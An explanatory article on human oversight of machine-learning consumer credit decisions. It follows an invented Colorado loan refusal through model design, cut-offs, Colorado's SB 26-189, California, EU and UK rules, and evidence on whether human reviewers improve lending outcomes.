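# Human oversight of machine-learning decisions in consumer credit

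## How a machine-learning model decides on a loan

Consumer credit is money that people borrow for personal or household use, through credit cards, car loans, mortgages and personal loans. A lender has to judge beforehand who will pay it back. Loan officers once did this mostly by reading files and meeting applicants. Over the past several decades, lenders have come to rely on credit models, which are formulas or programs that use data about an applicant to estimate the risk of non-payment. A growing number of lenders now use machine-learning credit models, in which an algorithm largely learns the structure and weights from past loans. Human oversight is the control that people keep over the results, at any point from the design of a model to the review of a single refusal.

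The example used throughout is a Colorado resident who applies through an online platform for a $10,000 personal loan. The platform runs the website and the model, and a partner bank makes the loans. The model estimates a 14% risk that the applicant will default (stop paying as agreed). The bank refuses applications with an estimated risk above its cut-off of 12%, so it refuses this one. No employee of the bank or the platform has read the file.

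### From application to decision

The applicant and the figures are invented, but the arrangement is real. Upstart, an online lending platform, described its version in a 2020 application to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. Each partner bank or credit union sets its eligibility rules, loan sizes, fees, interest rate range and target loss rate. A single model shared by all partners then evaluates the applicants who meet those eligibility rules. Bank staff therefore control the credit policy, while the platform's staff control the model.

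The applicant first enters an income, an employer and the amount wanted, and agrees to let the platform fetch a credit report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, drew up its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) in discussion with large banks. The framework lists what credit models traditionally take from these reports: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts and recent applications for new credit. Some lenders add alternative data from outside the traditional credit file, such as bank-account cash flow, rent payments or education. Upstart used education and employment history in 2020. Someone at the lender or the platform chooses these sources, and that choice is the earliest point of human control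 over the Colorado application.

The platform also has to check that the data are true. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes using AI models to verify income and identity and to detect fraud. The company also pays staff to do verification work. An employee who reads a payslip can correct a wrong income figure before it reaches the credit model, which may change the outcome more than any later review.

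Next, software converts the raw records into features, the variables that the model takes as inputs. Balances of $4,500 on cards with a combined limit of $6,000 become a utilisation rate of 75%. A payment that arrived 40 days late last spring becomes "one late payment in the past year". Developers write these definitions, and they could as easily have counted late payments over six months or three years. In 2020, Upstart said its model used more than 800 variables.

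The model uses the features to compute a probability of default over a fixed period. The figure of 14% describes a group: among 100 applicants with records like this one, the model's developers would expect about 14 to default. FinRegLab explains that credit models rank applicants by relative risk, while the actual rate of default at any given rank changes with economic conditions. Upstart publishes an index of this effect for its own unsecured personal loans. In June 2026 the index was about 1.5, meaning that economic conditions were adding roughly 50% to the risk of a loan compared with the baseline. If a lender scaled its estimates in proportion, an applicant with a 14% estimate under those conditions would have an estimate of a little over 9% under baseline conditions, well below the bank's cut-off. People decide how to make that adjustment. They also decide when to replace the model,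 because banks train their credit models in batches and a model stays fixed until its developers release a new version.

The bank then applies the cut-off. A simple calculation shows where a figure like 12% might come from. Suppose the bank earns $900 on a $10,000 loan that the borrower repays, and loses $6,600 on one that defaults. At a risk of 12%, expected gain and expected loss are equal:

0.88 × $900 = $792 and 0.12 × $6,600 = $792.

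At a 14% probability of default, the expected gain falls to $774 and the expected loss rises to $924, so the bank would expect to lose $150 on the Colorado loan. Managers, not the model, set the cut-off, based on costs, prices and their appetite for risk. A bank that wanted to grow quickly could choose 15% and approve the same applicant.

Managers can also have staff judge the applications near the cutoff. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with a credit score of 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600 and reviews those in between more closely. The most common US scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. With a similar band from 12% to 15%, the Colorado application would go to a loan officer, who could then make an override, a decision that departs from what the model's output implies.

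The lender sets a price for each applicant who passes, and riskier borrowers pay more. FinRegLab gives the example of a mortgage at 6% for a borrower with a score of 760 and at 6.7% for one with a score of 660. Approval and price are closely linked. In the calculation above, a rate that brought in about $1,075 on each repaid loan would move the break-even risk to 14%. The bank cannot raise the rate without limit, because larger payments may push some borrowers into default, and lenders and the law set ceilings. In Upstart's system, a model assigns an interest rate to each possible loan, and applicants are refused if the rate is above the partner's maximum, even if they meet all the baseline rules. The person who sets the maximum rate in such a system is in effect setting the cut-off for approval. No loan on the platform carried an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan including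 certain fees, above 35.99%.

The last step is the adverse action notice, in which US law requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. Developers choose the method that selects the reasons, and compliance staff write the wording. The notice also provides a final chance for human oversight, since an applicant who spots an error can ask the bank to look again, and an employee can reopen the case.

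The bank named on the loan agreement often does not keep the loan. Upstart reports that in the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the loan principal from its marketplace, lending partners kept or bought 31%, and 8% stayed on Upstart's own books. Investors bear much of the risk of a model they do not run, and the returns they demand affect the rates applicants see. Upstart has applied for a national bank charter, and Pape (2026) reports in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that the company expects its own bank to replace its partners as the "primary originator". If that happens, one company would control both the credit policy and the model for those loans.

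### Scorecards and boosted trees

The older kind of credit model is the points scorecard. Behind it usually stands logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ, with probability of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here each x is a feature, each b is a weight, and z is the logarithm of the odds of default. Lenders rescale the weights into points so that more points mean less risk. An invented scorecard might give the Colorado applicant 15 points for one late payment in the past year, 10 for using more than 70% of the card limits and 25 for eight years of credit history, for a total of 50. If every 20 points double the odds of repayment, lowering the risk from 14% to 12% takes about five more points, so the pass mark is 55. Anyone with the scorecard can see that with no late payment the applicant would have scored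 40 on that line instead of 15, reached 75 and passed easily.

A scorecard is easy to read because it subtracts the same 25 points for a late payment whoever the applicant is. FinRegLab describes relationships that a plain scorecard misses. A recent late payment may be a much weaker warning on a card the borrower hardly ever uses than on one in constant use. Risk may rise slowly with debt until debt reaches a certain share of income, and steeply after that. People who use a moderate part of their available credit may be safer than those who use almost none or nearly all of it. Developers can build some of these relationships into a scorecard by hand, by transforming features or making separate cards for different groups of borrowers, but the work is slow, and most such models have fewer than a dozen groups.

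Gradient-boosted trees, a common type of machine-learning model, find these patterns automatically. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether there is a recent late payment and, if so, the next might be whether the borrower uses that account often. Each path through the questions ends in a number. A boosted model contains hundreds of small trees. The algorithm adds them one at a time, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. To score an application, the software runs it through every tree and sums the numbers.

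If 10% of all borrowers default, the model starts every applicant at −2.20 in the logarithmic units of z. For the Colorado applicant, the tree about late payments adds 0.30 because the late card is in regular use, a tree about job history subtracts 0.12, and the remaining trees together add 0.20. The total is −1.82, which converts to a 14% probability of default and is above the cut-off of 12%, or −1.99. The late payment has no fixed effect on the total, because it also affects the results of many other trees, by a different amount in each depending on the rest of the file.

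Lenders hope machine-learning models will predict repayment more accurately, especially for people whom older models assess poorly. About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, according to FinRegLab, and in 2020 about 12.5% had too little to receive the most widely used credit scores. Better predictions would let a lender approve more applicants who will repay and fewer who won't.

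The size of the gain in practice is harder to establish. For its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, Upstart simulated decisions on everyone who applied through its platform in 2025, once with its own model and once with a "traditional" model that used seven inputs. Its own model approved 41% more applicants, and at equal approval rates its APRs were 33% lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself and trained it on loans from its own platform. The two models use different data as well as different algorithms, so the gap does not measure what trees add to a scorecard. The simulation also cannot show whether the additional borrowers would have repaid. Returns on actual loans have been mixed. In mid-2026, the company forecast that loans made in the last three quarters of 2023 and in the first and last quarters of 2024 would fall short of their target returns, while loans from 2025 onward would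 meet theirs.

The main drawback is reduced transparency. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) explains that the complexity that makes these models more accurate also makes it harder to understand how they assessed a particular person. To address this, developers can limit the model in advance, for instance by keeping the trees shallow, or apply separate tools afterwards to estimate how much each feature contributed. A flexible model can also fit its training data too closely and then perform worse on new applicants, so it needs more testing and monitoring.

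Lenders that use logistic regression often add written credit policies to cover what the formula leaves out. FinRegLab counts it as an advantage that machine learning can reduce the number of these rules. Fewer rules are simpler to administer, but removing them can make oversight harder, because a manager can read, question and repeal a written rule but not a pattern spread across hundreds of decision trees. Banks have so far avoided wide use of generative AI, or of models that keep learning while in operation, for credit decisions, because they doubt that they could manage the risks.

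### How much lending runs without a person

Upstart (2026) reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 involved no human work on its side, compared with 92% a year earlier. Upstart (2025) reported 91% for the third quarters of both 2024 and 2025. The share has hardly changed in two years, while the number of loans per quarter has roughly tripled, from 188,149 to 558,014. The model's training data also grew, from more than 9 million repayment events in 2020 to over 100 million at the end of 2025, according to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*.

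For personal loans, the 91% figure covers the process from the first rate request to the payment of the money. For car loans and home equity lines of credit, it covers the process only up to approval, partly because some local rules require a person to act before funding. It counts only work by Upstart, so a partner bank's employee could still have looked at a file. It also counts only loans that were made, and 19.7% of rate inquiries in the second quarter of 2026 ended in a loan. The figure excludes all other inquiries, including those from people who were refused or turned an offer down, so it would exclude the Colorado applicant.

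One online specialist does not represent the whole market. FinRegLab estimated in 2021 that machine-learning models were in effect deciding the applications of tens of thousands of consumers and small-business owners every week. This estimate indicates the scale of use but not the share of lending involved. Banks adopted machine learning for fraud detection decades ago but have been slower to use it for loan decisions, for both regulatory and technical reasons.

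### The laws and the agencies

Two federal statutes matter most for the Colorado refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and the receipt of public assistance, and it entitles a refused applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, applies the ban on discrimination to firms that regularly refer applicants to lenders, so the ban can cover the platform as well as the bank. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to dispute errors in their credit files, and it requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered the score.

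Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, with or without hostility, as a bank would if it applied a 12% cut-off to women and a 15% cut-off to men. Disparate impact arises when a rule that is neutral on its face burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A model that marked down graduates of certain colleges could have a disparate impact if those colleges enrolled mostly Black students and the variable did little to help predict default. The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 to exclude disparate impact from ECOA, but some state laws still cover it.

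Supervision depends on the type of lender. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises those that have not. The CFPB writes Regulation B and examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and certain non-bank lenders, for compliance with consumer law. State banking departments charter and examine state banks and usually license non-bank lenders. State attorneys general enforce state consumer-protection and civil-rights laws and can also enforce some federal consumer law. If the partner bank in the example has a national charter, its main supervisor is the OCC. If it has a state charter, for example from Utah, that state's banking department supervises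 it together with the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, and Colorado's attorney general may still look into how it treats a Colorado borrower.

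## What counts as human oversight, and where the law requires it

Nobody read the Colorado application before the bank refused it, but people had influenced the result. Developers chose the variables, managers set the cut-off at 12%, and the bank's directors answer to a supervisor for how it lends. Laws differ on which of these kinds of control count as human oversight.

### Kinds of oversight

A human in the loop reviews and approves each output before it takes effect. If the Colorado bank worked this way, a loan officer would read the file alongside the 14% estimate and have to agree to any refusal before it went out. A human on the loop monitors a running system and can step in, but the system does not wait for approval. An analyst might check every morning what share of applications the model refused overnight, and suspend the model if the share had jumped from 60% to 85%. The analyst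 would probably notice a broken data feed that affected thousands of people, but would almost certainly miss a late payment recorded by mistake in one person's file.

Design-time control is people's control over a model's data, objective, constraints and cut-off before the lender puts the model into use. It affects every applicant, including those who would never think to complain. But the people who exercise it work with averages and test results, and know nothing about the individuals who will later apply.

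Review on request starts only when a refused applicant asks a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer sees far fewer files than a loan officer in the loop would and can spend longer on each. The applicant can also supply something missing from the file, such as a letter from the card company admitting that it recorded a late payment by mistake. But the review helps only applicants who know about it and ask for it.

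A person or firm can also be accountable for results without anyone reviewing individual decisions. A bank that must pay damages if its model discriminates is accountable in this sense, and so is a chief risk officer who has to explain rising defaults to the board. Accountability gives people a reason to use the other kinds of control, but does not by itself enable anyone to change the Colorado decision.

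### Hard cases

A human can be "in the loop" without influencing any decision, because the term describes only a position in a process. Meaningful human review requires a trained person who has the authority and information to change a decision and does not default to the system's output. For example, a clerk who must press "approve" before each refusal goes out is in the loop, because no refusal takes effect without the click. But a clerk who handles 400 files in an eight-hour day, at 72 seconds per file, and approves every refusal is not providing meaningful review.

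A reviewer who sees only the score may have plenty of time and full authority to override the decision. But the screen shows only an estimate of 14% and a cut-off of 12%, which the software has already compared. If the late payment in the Colorado file were a credit bureau's mistake, the reviewer could not find out, and an override would be a guess.

A committee that sets the cut-off and never sees an applicant has much more power than either of them, because it can reverse many refusals at once, including the Colorado one, by raising the cut-off. This counts as oversight of the lending policy, but the committee cannot catch an error in one person's record. If a law promises review of a refusal, a bank could not comply by producing records of the committee's meetings.

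The hardest case is the reviewer who may override the model and never has. Agreement in a single case says very little. Suppose that a model and an independent loan officer each reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 82% of cases:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Over 200 files, such an officer would disagree with the model about 36 times, and the chance of no disagreements would be negligible. Real officers and models would agree more often than this because they work from the same credit report and so make some of the same mistakes. Still, a long record without overrides is good evidence that the officer is deferring to the model, unless all the files were clear-cut. To establish whether the officer is deferring, a bank would need to know what the officer read, how long they spent reading it and what they wrote down before deciding.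 Whether reviewers who follow these steps make better decisions is a separate empirical question.

### What US federal law requires instead

No federal statute requires a person to take part in an ordinary consumer credit decision, and Regulation B expressly allows for decisions without human involvement. It defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically and may determine on its own whether an applicant is creditworthy.

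Regulation B does set four design conditions that a credit scoring system must meet to count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." Its developers must build it from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable period beforehand. Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests. The developers must use accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it, and the lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it when necessary. A system that meets these conditions may use age as a variable, as long as age does not count against applicants who are 62 or older. The regulation treats every other system as "judgmental" and restricts its use of age more tightly, which gives lenders an incentive to use a well-tested formula rather than a loan officer's discretion.

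The remaining federal duties concern discrimination, reasons and data. The bank generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send the adverse action notice. If the notice mentions a late payment that never happened, the applicant can dispute it with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Even if the bureau deletes the entry, neither ECOA nor the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to reconsider the refusal, so the applicant would have to apply again and would probably get another automated answer. Bank supervisors expect people to test and monitor credit models, but not to read each file.

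### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado has gone further than federal law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people the right to request human review of an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so it may cover a bank's refusal of credit from that date.

The Act replaced a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The Colorado General Assembly's bill record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that the bill was introduced on 1 May and signed by the governor on 14 May, after final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new Act omits the earlier law's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Most of those were forms of design-time control,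 so Colorado's law now focuses less on how a model is designed and more on what happens after a refusal. The new Act keeps, in a changed form, the 2024 law's appeal with human review where technically feasible.

#### Which decisions the Act covers

The Act covers decisions on seven subjects, one of which is "a financial or lending service". The Colorado General Assembly defined automated decision-making technology as technology that uses personal data to compute an output, such as a score or prediction, for use in a decision about an individual. Machine learning is not required, so the definition includes points scorecards as well as boosted trees. It excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. The Act also excludes fraud prevention, including identity checks. If the platform's software had stopped the Colorado application because it suspected a stolen identity,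 the applicant would probably have no right to a review, even if the suspicion was wrong.

An adverse outcome can be a refusal or a bad price. The terms must be materially worse than those for similar consumers and likely to materially limit access to the service. A loan offer at 35% might qualify if comparable borrowers got 20%. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the attorney general's draft of 11 August, began its list of financial services with the extension of credit. The adopted list also includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Lenders therefore also have to consider automated decisions about people who already have a loan.

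#### "Materially influence"

The right to review applies only if the system's output "materially influenced" the decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant. The Colorado refusal easily meets both conditions, because the 14% estimate was the only reason for it and an estimate of 11% would have led to approval.

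It is harder to tell whether the Act applies when a person also takes part in the decision. Suppose the bank refers estimates between 12% and 15% to a loan officer. The officer glances at an applicant's 14% estimate, spends 40 minutes on the bank statements, decides that the income is too unstable and refuses the loan. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two possible tests for such cases. Under Standard 1, an output would fall outside the Act only if its impact was trifling or incidental. It would not be enough that something else mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output could fall outside the Act if independent information played a significantly larger role. The Act would probably cover the loan officer's refusal under Standard 1, but might not under Standard 2. If the Act did not cover it, the applicant would have no right to a further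 review, on the reasoning that a person had already made the decision.

Both versions presumed that a score was a material influence if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it matched the outcome. The firm could then present evidence to the contrary. Under Standard 1, the officer could have shown independence by recording a judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the test was whether the officer had analysed substantial other information, understood it and had the authority to act on it.

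The Department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but criticized the presumption. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would still trigger it, so Crenshaw argues that the draft confuses correlation with causation and weakens the incentive to use human reviewers. The objection about correlation has merit, since a competent officer will agree with a good model most of the time. But the presumption has limited consequences, because it determines only whether a firm owes the applicant disclosures and a chance of review, not whether the firm has done anything wrong. The firm also holds the records that could rebut it.

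The final wording seems to partly meet the objection. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about recruitment, quotes the text that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. Under that text, the presumption arises when the firm has reviewed the score "before or during the decision-making process". The evidence that can rebut it now includes a decision that departed from the score and proof that the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot, and neither could the 72-second clerk.

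Crenshaw also asked the Department to confirm that the Act does not cover fixed cut-off rules, because such rules exercise no discretion of their own. In credit, a bank can refuse everyone with an income below $20,000 without estimating risk, but a bank that refuses everyone with an estimated risk above 12% is acting directly on a model's output. An exemption that covered both kinds of rule would remove most automated lending from the Act, including the Colorado refusal.

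#### The conditions of meaningful human review

If the Act applies and the applicant asks, the bank must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The Colorado General Assembly also set four conditions.

- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available. For the Colorado applicant, this would mean the credit report, proof of income and perhaps bank statements. A reviewer who saw only the score would fail here.
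- The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer does not default to the system's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The firm need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

The condition about information depends heavily on the platform that built the model, because a bank employee can know the model's limitations only if the platform has documented them. The Act therefore requires developers to give the firms that use their systems a statement of known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review.

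The condition against defaulting to the model is harder to enforce because it concerns a state of mind. A reviewer who reads everything and still refuses may have thought independently or may have looked for reasons to agree with the model. The Act governs how the review is done but doesn't dictate the result, so the reviewer can keep to the 12% cut-off, find that the late payment was genuine and confirm the refusal. An applicant may correct false data but has no right to have a prediction or score corrected, so a complaint that 14% is too high will fail unless something in the file is wrong or missing.

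Staney reports that the adopted rules also require a firm to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in the review. That wording seems to prevent a reviewer from having a chatbot summarise the bank statements, but it is less clear whether the reviewer may use the credit model itself. If the reviewer finds that the late payment never happened, the obvious next step is to rerun the model without it and see whether the estimate drops below 12%. A strict reading would forbid this during the review, and the reviewer would have to estimate the effect unaided.

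#### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

A firm must offer an opportunity for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is the largest qualification to the requirement. The Act does not define the phrase, but PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request. The limit will therefore depend largely on how the attorney general applies those rules.

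A rough calculation shows what is at stake for a lender. Suppose a review takes 45 minutes and costs the bank $30. Suppose also that it sometimes uncovers a wrong late payment, and that without the error the applicant's risk is 10%. With the earlier figures of $900 earned on a repaid loan and $6,600 lost on a default, the bank would expect to gain $150 by making that loan:

0.90 × $900 − 0.10 × $6,600 = $150.

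The reviews would cover their cost if one in five found such an error. If only one in 50 did, the bank would spend $1,500 for each $150 it gained, and it might argue that reviewing every $10,000 loan was commercially unreasonable. This calculation leaves out the benefit to the applicant. An interpretation based only on the lender's costs would make the right weakest for small loans, which lenders automate most.

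#### Banks and platforms

The 2024 law treated a bank or credit union as compliant if regulators examined it under AI guidance that was at least as strict as the state's own requirements and included regular audits for discrimination. SB 26-189 has no equivalent provision. It keeps special provisions for insurers and health-care organisations, but its only accommodation for lenders is that a federal adverse action notice also satisfies the state's disclosure rules if it contains everything they require. As written, the Act therefore requires the partner bank to give the Colorado applicant a review, whether the bank has a state or a national charter. Federal law may preempt that duty for national banks.

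Dividing the work between bank and platform also complicates the review. The bank makes the lending decision, so it appears to be the "deployer", the party that must provide the review. But the platform runs the model, deals with the applicant through its website and employs the people who know how the estimate was made. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked whether its rules should specify the duties of vendors that operate a system for another firm, and whether those vendors should sometimes make the disclosures themselves. Without a clear answer, an applicant might send a request to the platform, which could forward it to a bank that has nobody trained to handle it.

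#### The status of the rules

At the hearing on 26 October, banks, technology firms and other businesses asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer and privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wanted stronger rules. The attorney general kept the start date of 1 January 2027. As of 3 December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

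Enforcement may be modest even without the lawsuit. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, so an applicant cannot use it to sue a bank for refusing a review. Until 2030, a firm normally has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can bring a case, except when the violation is knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first year. Crenshaw quotes the Department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

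Suppose the bank refuses the Colorado applicant on 4 January 2027. It must send the disclosures, with an explanation of the right to review, by 3 February. If the applicant asks for a review on 10 February and both periods run from the request, the bank must confirm by 20 February and finish the review by 27 March. An applicant who needed the $10,000 for a car repair will probably have borrowed elsewhere by then.

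### California's narrower rules

California's privacy regulator has written its own rules on automated decisions, which businesses must also follow from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the two states' thresholds differ greatly and that California's rules can apply only to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, the underlying privacy law.

California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Neither the clerk who approves everything nor the reviewer who sees only the score counts as involved. The loan officer who spends 40 minutes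 on the bank statements does, so the rules do not apply to that decision. Because California's test is whether a competent person took part, rather than how much the score mattered, as in Colorado, a lender can avoid California's rules by employing such a person.

For decisions within that scope, consumers can generally opt out of the automated process in advance. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The list of significant decisions includes loans, so a fully automated refusal seems at first to be clearly covered.

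In practice, California's rules apply to few lending decisions because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that a financial institution collects or uses under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. It also largely exempts the use of credit reports regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Nearly everything in the Colorado applicant's file falls under one of these exemptions. If the same person lived in Sacramento and were refused, California's rules would probably provide neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The rules would matter to the lender mainly for other data, such as the data it uses to screen its own job applicants.

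Colorado's Act (SB 26-189) covers data sets that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. It refers to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act only to clarify that nobody has to disclose information in breach of that law. Colorado's law is therefore the more important of the two for consumer lending, although California has about seven times as many residents.

### The European Union

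Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if legislation authorises it or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When a lender relies on necessity or consent, the applicant can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

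Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a lender cannot avoid it by adding a clerk who approves every output. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The question is harder when one company calculates the score and another makes the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case on 7 December 2023, involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score, and she asked the bureau for details of how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her general information and argued that it only supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always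 led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, the bureau would escape Article 22 because it did not make the decision, and the bank might escape because an employee had signed off. The bank would also be unable to explain a calculation it had not made. Whether the score counts as an automated decision therefore depends on how heavily the lender relies on it, even if an employee gives the final approval.

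If the Colorado applicant lived in Munich, the refusal would fall under Article 22 even without the SCHUFA judgment, because no person took part. The bank would need one of the three grounds and would have to offer human intervention. If the bank added a clerk who followed the platform's score almost every time, the platform's calculation could count as the decision. The case of the 40-minute loan officer is less clear, and would depend on how often officers at that bank approved people whom the model rated badly. If the bank's records showed that officers never overrode the model, that would be strong evidence against the bank.

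Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers a further right whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. They can ask the lender for an explanation, give an opinion and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so the loan officer's participation would not remove it. It has no exception for commercially unreasonable reviews.

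The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. It classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when their own evidence should make them question it. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

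None of this requires a person to approve every loan. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no comparable rule for credit scoring, so a bank could comply by having people on the loop who monitor the model and can intervene. The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Until then, the applicant in Munich relies on the GDPR and the consumer credit rules. Afterwards, the bank will also need trained overseers, although they may never see the applicant's file.

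### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026. A lender no longer has to justify a fully automated decision on one of three narrow grounds, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. It can refuse a loan automatically using ordinary financial data if it gives the applicant information about the decision and allows them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

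Under the Act, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, a lender must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which includes automatically predicting whether someone will repay. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful. Parliament left most of the detail to regulations and guidance, unlike Colorado, which lists the qualities of a reviewer in its statute.

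For an applicant in Leeds with the same file, the automated refusal would be lawful in itself, but the bank would have to involve a person if the applicant asked. That duty is not limited by commercial reasonableness. The law is less certain if a bank employee takes part but relies heavily on a credit bureau's score. The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

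## Whether human reviewers improve credit decisions

Applicants in Munich and Leeds can already ask a person to look again at an automated refusal, and the Colorado applicant may be able to from January 2027. The usual argument for such rights is that a reviewer will correct the model's mistakes. It depends on four premises:

- Credit models make errors that matter to individual applicants.
- A reviewer can recognise those errors.
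- The reviewer adds fewer errors than they remove.
- The gain is worth the cost across thousands of applications.

Reasonable evidence supports the premise about errors, but the evidence on whether reviewers improve decisions is mixed. Reviewers tend to help when they have information the model lacked or can see how it reached its estimate. Otherwise they often do no better than the model, and sometimes do worse.

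### Errors a person could correct

A bank can refuse someone who would have repaid without making an error. Among 100 applicants with an estimated default risk of 14%, about 86 would repay. The bank refuses all 100 because it cannot tell the 86 from the other 14, and a reviewer with the same records usually can't either. A reviewer can correct an estimate only if it is wrong for an identifiable reason, such as a false record, a fact missing from the model's data, or a change in economic conditions since the model's training.

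Bankers describe cases in which the model lacked a relevant fact. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on German consumer lending, ten of whom worked for lenders. One bank adviser told them about a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system had no way to record this and treated him as having no income. Another banker recalled a home loan to parents on parental leave that an employee got approved by processing it manually. Online application forms often have no free-text field where applicants could explain such circumstances.

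The banks in these interviews used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and Züger and colleagues did not measure how the manual decisions turned out. The interviews show that such cases exist but not how common they are. A machine-learning model with hundreds of variables might handle some of these cases better than fixed rules do, but it cannot account for a pension that starts next year unless a developer has included that information.

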